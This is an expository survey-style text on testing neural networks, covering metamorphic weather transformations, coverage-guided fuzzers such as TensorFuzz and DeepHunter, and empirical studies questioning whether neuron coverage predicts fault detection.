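With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours, of which 4,112 (65%) came from the Rambo model on images with added fog. Tian and colleagues checked the reports by hand and judged 130 (about 2%) to be false alarms, though they acknowledged that such judgements are subjective.

The total depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Tolerance if MSE is 0.06 | Simple transformations | Rain | Fog |
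|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

The count for simple transformations also depends on a filter. Tian and colleagues recognised that a large rotation, such as 30°, can change the correct steering angle, so they counted a simple transformation only if the network's average error on the transformed images stayed close to its error on the originals, within 0.03 in the table. This removes transformations that change the right answer, but it also removes any that the network handles badly overall, which are among the failures a tester most wants to find.

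### DeepRoad's rain and snow

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that DeepTest's weather effects looked fake. The fog resembled a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and the rain was a set of lines drawn over the picture. If a network fails on such an image, the cause may be the unrealistic image rather than a defect in the network.

They generated weather with a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. They trained it on sunny Udacity footage and YouTube videos of driving in snow and heavy rain. The system learned to convert both kinds of image into a shared code describing the scene, then turn that code into an image with either kind of weather. Training did not require pictures of the same road in both conditions.

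DeepRoad compares the network's angle on each generated image with its angle on the original, and reports an inconsistency if they differ by more than a set bound. It needs no human labels. These are the counts for three Udacity networks:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
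| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's 5,279 inconsistencies in rain look more like one systematic breakdown than thousands of separate errors. All of them exceeded 40°, which for a car that can steer at most 25° either way means swinging from nearly full lock on one side to nearly full lock on the other. Flicker between the generated frames may have caused this, because DeepRoad converts each frame separately and Autumn calculates the apparent motion in the video before it steers. Zhang and colleagues instead suggested that Autumn does worse because it doesn't use earlier frames, which the other designs can do.

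They judged the realism of their images by eye and did not report the number of false alarms. A realistic snow image can still show a slightly different bend in the road, which makes the original steering angle wrong.

### What a violation proves

If a relation is true, two correct outputs must satisfy it, so a violation proves that at least one output is wrong. It doesn't show which. Murphy, Shen and Kaiser made this point about metamorphic testing in general: the error may be in the first output, the second or both. Suppose a tester brightens a picture of a 4, which should not change the answer:

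| Output for the original | Output for the brighter copy | Violation? | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | No | Neither |
| 4 | 9 | Yes | Second |
| 9 | 4 | Yes | First |
| 9 | 7 | Yes | Both |
| 9 | 9 | No | Both |

Without a label for the original, the tester can't distinguish the three violations from one another, or the first row from the last. Using the network's first answer as the correct label would be a mistake in the third and fourth rows.

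If the relation is false, violating it does not show that the network made a mistake. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, so a network that correctly reads the two pictures as 6 and 9 violates the relation "rotation does not change the digit". A network that answers 6 both times satisfies the relation but misreads the second picture. The relation holds for 0 and 8, and for all digits if the rotation is small enough, but nobody can say exactly at what angle it stops holding for a particular handwritten digit.

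Even rare exceptions to a relation matter when real failures are rare too. Suppose a relation is false for 100 of 10,000 images. A network that gives the correct output for those images violates the relation and raises 100 false alarms. If it also violates the relation on 100 images where the relation is true, half of the alarms are false. If retraining cuts those real failures to 10, about 91% of the alarms on the same images are false.

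### Fog, and networks that never change their answer

A careful driver slows down in heavy fog, so a relation requiring the whole car to behave as it would in clear weather would penalise good driving. DeepTest avoids this problem because the networks it tests control only the steering. But if the fog hides a bend, no network can work out the correct angle from that image alone, yet the test still requires it to match the label from the clear image. A more sensible relation for a complete car would be that adding fog must never make it go faster.

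A relation that requires the output to stay the same is an *invariance*, and a network can satisfy every invariance by ignoring its input. For example, a network that always steers straight ahead would have no inconsistencies in DeepRoad, whatever the weather. Zhang and colleagues proposed using inconsistency counts to compare networks' robustness. Rwightman was the most consistent of the three networks, but Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above it in the Udacity competition.

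DeepTest's human labels offer some protection, but its tolerance grows with the network's own error. With λ = 5, a network whose answers never change can fail on at most a fifth of the images from any one transformation, because at most a fifth of its squared errors can exceed five times their average.

Some relations require the output to change, so a model that always returns the same output fails them. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives the example of adding objects to a picture without covering or altering the existing ones. An object detector should then count more objects.

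## Fuzzing trained networks

DeepTest's search, which altered road images and kept those that raised neuron coverage, was a simple form of *fuzzing*. A fuzzer repeatedly mutates inputs and keeps the ones that make the program do something new. Fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer had already found many serious bugs in ordinary software, and in 2018 several groups adapted the method to networks.

### The loop for ordinary programs

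Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, describe the loop of a typical fuzzer:

1. Choose an input, called a seed, from a stored collection.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping bits or combining it with another seed.
3. Run the program on the result and record which code it executes.
4. If the program crashes, report the input. If the input reaches new code, add it to the collection. Then start again.

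Suppose a program crashes on the letters BUG and checks them one at a time, looking at the second letter only if the first is B. Three random bytes have one chance in 16.8 million of causing the crash. A fuzzer that starts from AAA and replaces one random byte at a time needs 768 tries on average to put a B in first place. That input runs new code, so the fuzzer keeps it as a seed. If it always mutates the newest seed, it reaches BUG after about 2,300 tries.

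Coverage helps here because each new piece of code brings the fuzzer closer to the crash. The function `double` fails only on 0xdeadbeef, which it checks for in a single comparison. Every other input takes the same branch, so branch coverage can't guide the fuzzer towards the failure. The value of coverage guidance for a network likewise depends on whether new activations bring the fuzzer closer to failures.

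### TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, replaced four parts of the loop:

| | Ordinary program | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Any string of bytes | An image of the right size and pixel range, or text in the training data's characters |
| Mutation | Flipped bits, combined files | Random noise on an image, or one character added, deleted or replaced |
| New behaviour | Code that no earlier input reached | Activations far from any stored so far |
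| Failure | Usually a crash | Any condition the tester specifies |

TensorFuzz compares a new input's activations with the closest stored ones and keeps the input only if the distance between them exceeds a limit, L, which the tester sets. Without this limit, it would keep nearly every input, because two inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the output scores or the layer before them. TensorFuzz favours recent seeds when choosing which to use.

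Suppose the tester tracks two neurons, sets L to 2, and starts with one seed whose activations are (1, 1):

| Input | Made from | Activations | Closest stored | Distance | Failure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seed | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | No | Discarded |
| 2 | Seed | (1, 4) | (1, 1) | 3 | No | Kept as a seed |
| 3 | Input 2 | (2, 5) | (1, 4) | 1.4 | Yes | Reported, but not kept as a seed |

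Input 3 is one mutation away from input 2. Without input 2 in the collection, the fuzzer would have had to reach the failure from the original seed in a single mutation.

If input 3 had come before input 2, TensorFuzz would have kept input 3 and discarded input 2. The collection, like NLC, depends on the order of the inputs, but this matters less when searching for failures than when scoring a test suite.

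### What TensorFuzz found

Odena and Goodfellow first looked for *NaN* ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for undefined arithmetic such as 0 ÷ 0. They trained a digit classifier to 98% accuracy and deliberately gave it an unsafe loss calculation. No MNIST image triggered the fault, but TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs. Random search did not trigger it in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

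A NaN output is a failure whatever the picture shows, so this test needs no label. Odena and Goodfellow also argued that gradients may not help, because there is no straightforward way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN. An engineer could sometimes supply a measure, but only if they already suspected the cause. For instance, if the code takes the logarithm of a confidence, a gradient search could push that confidence towards zero.

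TensorFuzz also compared a network with a lower-precision copy of itself, which engineers often use to save memory and computing time. The 32-bit original and the 16-bit copy agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, TensorFuzz found disagreements for about 70% of the images tried, while random search with the same number of mutations found none. Rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, so the two copies should disagree mainly where the top two classes are almost tied. The limit is also generous, since it allows a change of 102 grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

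In a third test, TensorFuzz and random search each ran once for 24 hours on a small text-generating model. TensorFuzz produced six of ten forbidden words, and random search produced one.

These are large differences, but Odena and Goodfellow hardly describe their random search. If it always started from the original inputs, it never built one mutation on another, and TensorFuzz's advantage may come from accumulated changes rather than from its measure of activations. A fairer control would have kept as many mutated inputs as TensorFuzz did, but chosen them at random.

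### DeepHunter

DeepHunter works on batches of images, because a network can classify many at once. It gives each batch B a selection probability that falls with f(B), the number of times it has already used the batch:

P(B) = 1 − f(B)/γ, down to a minimum of p_min

With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.1, a new batch gets a probability of 1, a batch used five times gets 0.75, and one used 18 times or more gets 0.1. This spreads the effort more widely than favouring recent seeds. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared the two approaches on four image collections. On average, TensorFuzz's rule produced failures from 7% of the starting images and DeepHunter's from 65%.

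Xie and colleagues also limit how far an image can be changed, on the assumption that a person would then still give it the same label. DeepHunter may shift, scale, shear or rotate an image only once, since several such changes in a row could make it unrecognisable. It may alter brightness, contrast, blur and noise repeatedly, as long as either the changes affect less than a fraction α of the pixels or every pixel changes by less than β × 255. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, a 784-pixel MNIST image could have up to 15 pixels changed by any amount, or all of them changed by less than 51 grey levels.

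The tester can plug in any of six coverage measures: five from DeepGauge and its predecessors, and a new one, bottom-k coverage, which counts the least active neurons. Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours with each measure on each of seven networks:

| Measure guiding the search | Average coverage, start → end | Failures found, all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% → 33.9% | 19,500 |
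| Multisection | 28.8% → 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% → 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% → 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | 41.4% → 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% → 32.2% | 54,200 |

The number of failures did not track the gains in coverage. Multisection coverage rose the most but led to the second-fewest failures, and bottom-k coverage rose the least but led to the most. On LeNet-1, bottom-k coverage began and ended at 49.8%, yet that run found 8,600 failures, more than with any other measure, so mutation alone probably produced most of them.

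On ResNet-20, neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches, so the fuzzer could only apply single mutations to the batches it already had, and it found no failures. With the other coverage measures, it found between 6,100 and 7,900. A coverage measure may therefore help simply by letting the fuzzer keep enough images for mutations to build up.

### DLFuzz

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, replaced random mutation with gradient steps that raise this objective:

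objective(x) = (c₁ + … + cₖ) − c + λ(n₁ + … + nₘ)

Here c is the network's confidence in its original answer, c₁ to cₖ are its confidences in the next most likely classes, and n₁ to nₘ are the activations of the neurons targeted for activation. By default, k is 4 and m is 10. The objective resembles DeepXplore's but needs only one network, because DLFuzz compares the answer for the altered image with the answer for the original. DLFuzz keeps an intermediate image as a new seed if the image raises neuron coverage enough and the change is still tiny.

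Starting from 20 images per network, DLFuzz generated on average about 4.4 times as many adversarial examples as DeepXplore, with changes to the images that were about 90% smaller. Neuron coverage was only 2.86% higher. Choosing which neurons to activate took time, and on ResNet50, which has about 94,000 neurons, DLFuzz took 16.7 seconds per adversarial example, compared with 10.5 for DeepXplore.

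Guo and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the neurons: those that earlier tests had activated often, those activated rarely, those with the largest weights, and those close to the threshold. All four choices performed about equally, although one would expect the rarely activated neurons to raise coverage the most. The often-activated neurons seemed to do slightly better than the rest.

Coverage also grows when the search is not aimed at finding errors. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023), DLFuzz raised the neuron coverage of VGG-16 only slightly more slowly with random noise than with adversarial changes.

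### Solving for a coverage target

A fuzzer may never hit a particular target. *Concolic testing* (from "concrete" and "symbolic") calculates an input that does. For example, a concolic tester would run `double` on 5, record that the comparison with 0xdeadbeef was false, and pass the opposite condition to an equation solver, which would immediately return the failing input.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, built a version for networks called DeepConcolic. To raise neuron coverage, it repeats these steps:

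1. Pick a neuron that no test has activated, and the existing test that comes closest to activating it.
2. Fix every ReLU in the earlier layers as on or off, as it is for that test, which turns this part of the network into linear equations.
3. Add the condition that the chosen neuron's sum must be at least zero.
4. Solve for the nearest input that satisfies all of this.

In the toy network with h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂) and y = h₁ − h₂, the input (0.9, 0.2) makes the sum for h₂ −0.3, so the neuron is off and a gradient search like DeepXplore's would stall. The solver works with the sum itself and finds that moving each pixel by 0.075, to (0.825, 0.275), is just enough. But y only falls from 1.6 to 1.375, so the answer is still "car". Changing the answer would take a shift of more than 0.27 per pixel, so activating a neuron may do little to cause an error.

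Starting from one MNIST image, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage, compared with 81% to 83% for DeepXplore. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while Sun and colleagues let DeepConcolic run for up to 12 hours. On MNIST, 13.9% of the tests for neuron coverage were adversarial examples when the solver minimised the largest change to any pixel, compared with 0.5% when it minimised the number of changed pixels. For sign-sign coverage, which is much harder to satisfy, 0.02% of the tests were adversarial examples. A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), attributes the method's limited effectiveness to its focus on neuron activations, which represent a network's behaviour only shallowly.

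Solving for a target worked better when the target was the network's sensitivity, measured as the ratio of the change inside the network to the change in the image. Sun and colleagues searched for pairs of similar images with a high ratio. Around one MNIST digit, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, and their search found a pair with a ratio of 10.38.

### What coverage adds to the search

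A gradient attack already moves towards errors, so a coverage term is useful only if it improves on what the attack finds alone. In DeepXplore's own experiment, rewarding the activation of new neurons reduced the number of disagreements found between networks, and there was no evidence that the remaining disagreements had more varied causes.

Coverage has a better record against random mutation. Yuan and colleagues found that a search guided by NLC produced nearly twice as many misclassified images as random mutation. This is the best evidence that guidance helps an image fuzzer, but NLC rewards activations far from the average, so it may simply favour heavier distortion.

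The choice of measure seems to matter little. Vekariya and colleagues ran 84 combinations of coverage measure, seed-selection rule and image collection, and all seven measures led to similar coverage. One of the simplest, latent space class dispersion, keeps a mutated image if its activations are farther from the centre of its class than those of the image it came from. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it produced higher multisection coverage (79.8%) than a search guided by multisection coverage (75.8%). It took about two hours per run on average, against more than two days for multisection coverage. The seven measures may carry much the same information, or mutation may produce most of the coverage whichever measure the tester picks. Telling these explanations apart requires a run without the coverage signal.

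Such a run exists for ordinary code. *Coverage-Guided Tensor Compiler Fuzzing with Joint IR-Pass Mutation* (2022) describes a fuzzer for the compilers that translate networks into machine instructions. Adding coverage feedback to the fuzzer's simplest version improved code coverage. A compiler has real branches, so an input that reaches one branch can lead to others behind it, as in the BUG example.

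Other fuzzers for networks measure progress towards an error directly. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) argued that neuron coverage is a poor guide to robustness and used the loss instead. For an image that may move a distance of at most ε, they multiply ε by the length of the loss gradient to estimate how much further the loss could rise. With ε = 0.5 and a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, the estimate is 2.5. A value near zero suggests that the search has reached a peak, but it can also mean that the network is confidently right and the loss is flat, so the tester has to check the loss as well.

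A search can work without gradients or coverage. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) scores each image by subtracting the network's highest confidence in any wrong class from its confidence in the right one. An image with 0.6 for the right class and 0.3 for the runner-up scores 0.3, and a negative score means a misclassification. The search keeps the lowest-scoring images, combines and mutates them, and repeats. A falling score, unlike a newly activated neuron, always means that the image is closer to an error.

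Coverage plays a minor role in some recent fuzzers. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) describes a fuzzer in which half of the mutations, on average, are gradient steps. A failure adds 100 points to an input's priority as a seed, while new coverage adds 10. The fuzzer found up to four times as many failures as a version that processes one input at a time, given the same time. Zhang and Sui attribute its higher speed mainly to processing many inputs at once.

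## Whether coverage predicts the finding of faults

Coverage guidance assumes that, of two test suites for the same network, the one with higher coverage should find more faults. From 2019 onwards, several groups tested this on networks that classify images, recognise speech or steer cars. Most measured coverage and some form of success for many suites or many networks, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. The correlation is +1 if coverage and success give the same order, −1 if they give opposite orders, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers usually call values above 0.7 strong and values below 0.3 or 0.4 weak.

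### Errors in every region

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) gave a reason to doubt that coverage predicts the finding of faults. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples appeared throughout the regions into which coverage measures divide a network's activations, while natural images were very sparse. They concluded that earlier tools had probably found errors because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage.

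Suppose a coverage measure divides the possible activations into 1,000 regions, and the available photographs occupy 50 of them. If an attack can produce a misclassified image in almost any region, a tool that combines the attack with a reward for reaching new regions will increase coverage and find more failures as it runs. But the attack might have found just as many failures within the original 50 regions.

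DeepHunter's results fit this explanation, since one of its runs found thousands of failures without raising its coverage measure. If natural images are this sparse, a region that no test has reached may also be one that no real photograph would reach. But Li and colleagues used only two datasets, and later studies had to supply the measurements.

### Comparing one network with another

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 classifiers of digits or small colour photographs, attacked each one with three methods, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which gave them 100 networks, counting the originals. They measured each network's coverage on the standard test images and its robustness in two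 ways.

The *Lipschitz constant* limits how much the output can change when the input changes by a given amount. For a simple network, Dong and colleagues add up the sizes of the weights going into each neuron, take the largest total in each layer, and multiply these totals. In the toy network with h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂) and y = h₁ − h₂, the hidden neurons' totals are 3 and 4 and the output's total is 2, so the constant is 4 × 2 = 8. Changing x₁ and x₂ by 0.01 each can therefore change y by at most 0.08.

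The *CLEVER score* estimates how far one can alter a particular image before the answer might change. For the toy network, this distance can be calculated exactly. At (0.6, 0.4) the output is 0.2. It can fall by seven times the shift in each pixel, so the answer changes once each pixel moves by 0.2/7, or about 0.029.

Dong and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, from −0.16 to −0.29, and no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the Lipschitz constant. For the type of correlation they used, these values mean that the network with higher neuron coverage had the lower CLEVER score in roughly 58% to 65% of pairs. The only positive correlation was a weak one between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

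This result provides little information about test suites, because every network was tested on the same images. The differences came from the networks, which varied in design, size and training. A high score meant only that the standard images activated a large share of that network's neurons. Similarly, a single test might run every line of a ten-line program and a tenth of a large one, but that would not make the short program more reliable.

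Dong and colleagues also compared the coverage measures with one another. Neuron coverage, multisection coverage, top-k coverage and surprise adequacy rose and fell together, as did boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. So when several of these measures fail in the same study, their failures are not independent evidence.

### Raising coverage during an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues instead varied the test suites for each network. They used six classifiers and two steering networks, and each suite had 100 images. They altered the images with one of two gradient attacks while adding a penalty for uneven activity within a layer. The penalty is zero when all the neurons in a layer are equally active and grows as a few dominate. For two neurons with activity split 9 to 1, the penalty is about 0.37. They changed the attack's settings and the penalty's weight to produce 2,095 suites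 with different levels of neuron coverage.

They measured success in three ways. They used the share of altered images that the network got wrong as a proxy for the number of defects found. They measured naturalness with two standard scores for artificial images, one of which compares a separate image network's representations of the altered images and the originals. Finally, they measured how evenly the network's answers were spread across the classes. A ten-class network that gives only two answers, equally often, scores 0.30 out of 1 for evenness.

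Each measure produced 64 correlations with neuron coverage:

| Measure of success | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images the network got wrong | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Evenness of answers | 3 | 21 |

The two strong positive correlations between coverage and errors, 0.76 and 0.75, both came from one digit classifier under one attack. A similar classifier with half as many layers gave −0.23 and −0.18 under the same attack and at the same thresholds. Predictions became less evenly spread across classes because some classes activate more neurons than others, so the search for coverage pushed images towards those classes.

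The attack succeeded on 65% of images with no penalty, 53% with a penalty weight of 1, and 35% with a weight of 100,000. This is strong evidence that pursuing neuron coverage makes an attack less successful. It is weaker evidence about coverage itself, because the same small change to the image has to serve both the attack and the penalty, and almost any second goal might reduce the number of errors. DeepXplore's reward for activating new neurons had a similar effect.

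The experiment also doesn't show that a test suite is poor if it happens to have high coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but they did not call it useless.

### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

Coverage might still be useful if the tests that raise it make better training material. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied eight networks on three datasets. They generated tests with coverage-guided tools and two gradient attacks, retrained the networks on test sets with different levels of coverage, and measured how well the retrained networks withstood attacks.

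Robustness did not rise steadily with coverage. Coverage guidance could find adversarial examples, but effective adversarial examples did not necessarily raise coverage. The coverage-guided tools also tended to make larger and more visible changes to the images than the gradient attacks, so comparing the two mixes the effect of coverage with that of heavier distortion.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with four datasets and nine networks, and added a comparison that largely avoids this problem. They divided the images from coverage-guided fuzzing into those that had raised coverage and those that had not, then retrained networks on each group. The resulting networks did not differ significantly in quality.

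This is the most direct test of a coverage-guided fuzzer's basic rule, which is to keep an input if it raises coverage. The result is complicated by the order of the inputs. If a fuzzer produces two nearly identical images, the first may raise coverage and the second may not, so the images that raise coverage and those that don't can include close copies of each other. But the rule should at least filter out repetition and leave a more varied set, and the kept images did not produce better networks.

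Dong and colleagues had reached a similar result with a different method. For 75 retrained networks, they compared the coverage added by the adversarial examples with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no positive correlation for any coverage measure, and a negative one between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, a better predictor than coverage was how well the retrained network preserved the original's accuracy.

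### Suites of the same size

Large suites tend to have both higher coverage and more failures, simply because they contain more tests. Suppose a tester has six suites for one network:

| Suite | Tests | Coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40% | 3 |
| B | 100 | 42% | 1 |
| C | 100 | 44% | 3 |
| D | 1,000 | 70% | 22 |
| E | 1,000 | 72% | 20 |
| F | 1,000 | 74% | 22 |

Among suites of the same size, coverage did not predict the number of failures, although the two look closely linked across all six suites. The tester could have predicted the results just as well by counting the tests, which requires no access to the network.

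Chen and colleagues removed this confound by building 500 suites of each size, with 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, for nine combinations of network and dataset. Each suite mixed natural and adversarial inputs in a random proportion. They then checked whether coverage rose with the share of adversarial inputs. The size of the suite made little difference. These are some of the correlations for suites of 1,000:

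| Network | How the inputs were altered | Neuron coverage | Multisection | Strong activation | Likelihood-based surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | Carlini–Wagner | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Dave, steering | Blocked patches | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
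| Dave, steering | Changed lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | Attack on audio | −0.79 | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Across all 29 combinations of network and attack, multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation in only one and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best among the structural measures, with at least a moderate positive correlation in five combinations and a negative correlation in three.

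Chen and colleagues tested the slower sign-sign coverage on only one combination, a VGG-16 network with Carlini–Wagner images. Across 200 suites, the correlation was −0.54. Correlations for the other seven measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.12 on the same network and attack. Sign-sign coverage is harder to satisfy, but it was no better at identifying suites with more adversarial inputs. One network and one attack are too few to show whether this holds generally.

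Surprise coverage looks much better in the table, and Chen and colleagues considered the likelihood-based version the most promising of the measures they compared. It had at least a moderate positive correlation for five of the nine networks. This suggests that comparing activations with the training data may be useful in practice, but the result depends on where the tester sets the upper limit of the surprise scale.

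The figures in the table use the highest surprise score among the test inputs as the upper limit. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation for LeNet-5 with Carlini–Wagner images fell from 0.91 to −0.21, and the one for ResNet-20 fell from 0.68 to −0.86. A likely reason is that many adversarial inputs now lay above the limit and no longer counted, so suites with more of them had fewer inputs left to fill the buckets. A tester who doesn't know in advance which inputs are irrelevant has no good way to choose the limit.

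The share of adversarial inputs in a test suite is also an odd measure of the suite's success, because the experimenter added them. Chen and colleagues therefore built further suites from natural inputs alone and compared coverage with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. Of 61 correlations, 45 were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative.

These suites are not a very sensitive test. LeNet-5 classified 98.68% of the digits correctly, so a random suite of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, and most suites have between 9 and 17. With so little variation in the number of errors, even a useful measure might correlate only weakly with it.

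### Counting causes instead of failures

All of these studies count wrong answers or use robustness as a substitute for faults, so 50 near-copies of one misread digit can outweigh ten errors with different causes. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to count the different causes of the errors instead.

The study described each misclassified image by 512 features from VGG-16, an existing photograph classifier, along with the image's correct class and the class the tested network gave it. A program then clustered similar descriptions, and each cluster counted as one fault. For one LeNet-5 digit classifier, the misclassified images (1,215 from the test set and 8,055 from the training set) formed 85 clusters.

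To check whether the clusters were meaningful, they retrained two networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster at a time. On average, the retrained networks were right on 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that cluster, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. Images in a cluster seem to have something in common, but the networks' partial success on other clusters suggests that the clusters are not entirely separate faults.

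Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random suites of natural images at each of five sizes, for six combinations of network and dataset. The networks were only 83% to 88% accurate, so even the smaller suites contained a fair number of errors. For each coverage measure, this gave 30 correlations with the number of clusters found:

| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
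| Multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |
| Geometric diversity | 30 |

The seven coverage measures have 18 significant positive correlations out of 210, compared with about five expected by chance, so there may be a faint link between coverage and faults. With 60 suites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed weaker ones. But no coverage measure worked consistently across networks and sizes, as it would have to for a tester to rely on it.

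### Diversity as an alternative

*Geometric diversity*, the last row of the table, ignores the network under test. It measures how different the images in a suite are from one another. Aghababaeyan and colleagues put the VGG-16 features of each image in a row of a matrix V and calculated

G = det(V Vᵀ)

G is the square of the volume that the rows span. Suppose each image has only two features. Images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square with an area of 1, so G is 1. Images at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) span an area of 0.6, so G is 0.36. Two identical images span no area, so G is 0.

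To check that geometric diversity increases with the variety of images, Aghababaeyan and colleagues started with suites of 100 images from one class and replaced some of them with images from a second class, a third and so on up to ten. The measure rose each time. It was also three to five times faster to compute than surprise coverage, and it needs no access to the network's internals or training data.

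The link is weaker than a perfect score of 30 out of 30 suggests. For four of the six combinations, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, so even the highest of these accounts for only about 15% of the variation in how the suites rank by faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues expected the correlations to be higher if researchers had a more direct way to identify faults.

The comparison may also be circular, because VGG-16 features define both the diversity score and the fault clusters. A suite with varied features may reach more clusters simply because the clusters are groups of those features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues partly addressed this by clustering the whole test set, including correctly classified images, for two of the networks. They found no significant positive correlation between the number of these general clusters in a suite and the number of fault clusters. A stronger check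 would define the faults without VGG-16, for instance by having people sort the failures by cause.

In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images. The case for diversity therefore depends on accepting the clusters as faults. If they are faults, geometric diversity can help a tester choose images that reveal different problems, though not necessarily more errors.

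Diversity and coverage were also largely unrelated. Of 175 correlations between them, only 13 were positive and significant. This undermines the idea that coverage at least roughly measures how varied the test images are.

### The same dispute over ordinary code

Researchers who tested neuron coverage disagreed about how well code coverage works. Yan and colleagues took it as largely established that software improves steadily as developers write tests to raise coverage and fix the bugs those tests reveal. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared their own negative results with those in Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes's 2014 paper, *Coverage is not strongly correlated with test suite effectiveness*.

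According to Chen and colleagues, Inozemtseva and Holmes found a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness for Java programs when suite size was held constant. An earlier study of C and C++ programs by Akbar Namin and James Andrews found that coverage was sometimes correlated with effectiveness after the same adjustment.

The two positions are compatible. As a developer adds tests to a suite, neither its coverage nor the number of bugs it finds can fall. But if two suites have 100 tests each, the one with higher coverage will not necessarily find more bugs.

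Comparing test sets of the same size may not suit every purpose. Developers often raise coverage by adding tests, so controlling for size removes part of the effect they want. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria, and test set size*, noted substantial confusion among researchers about whether and how to control for size. But a same-size comparison is the relevant one for a tester who can label only 1,000 images and must decide which to choose.

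Coverage therefore predicts faults less well in networks than in ordinary programs, but the gap is smaller than the analogy with code coverage might suggest. The link weakened to low or moderate for Java programs, while the structural measures for networks often had no significant correlation with success, and some had a strongly negative one.

### Coverage as a guide to what is untested

A defender of coverage can reply that it was meant to show which parts of a program the tests have missed, not to predict the number of faults. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line of code they never run. A report of 60% statement coverage is therefore useful even if the other 40% turns out to be correct, and a low correlation with faults does not make it less useful.

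This defence works well for code coverage but poorly for neural networks. A programmer can read the condition that leads to an unexecuted line and write a test that meets it. A tester who learns that neuron 212 never exceeded 0.75 does not know what kind of picture would activate it, or whether any natural picture would.

Neuron coverage can also be high when a test set has obvious gaps. Sun and colleagues reached 90% with pictures of the digit 0 alone. A tester could see from a list of the labels that the other nine digits were missing, but not from the coverage figure.

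Finer coverage measures leave more regions uncovered, but adding more ordinary images covers many of them, as it did on ResNet-20. An uncovered region may therefore mean only that the test suite is small.

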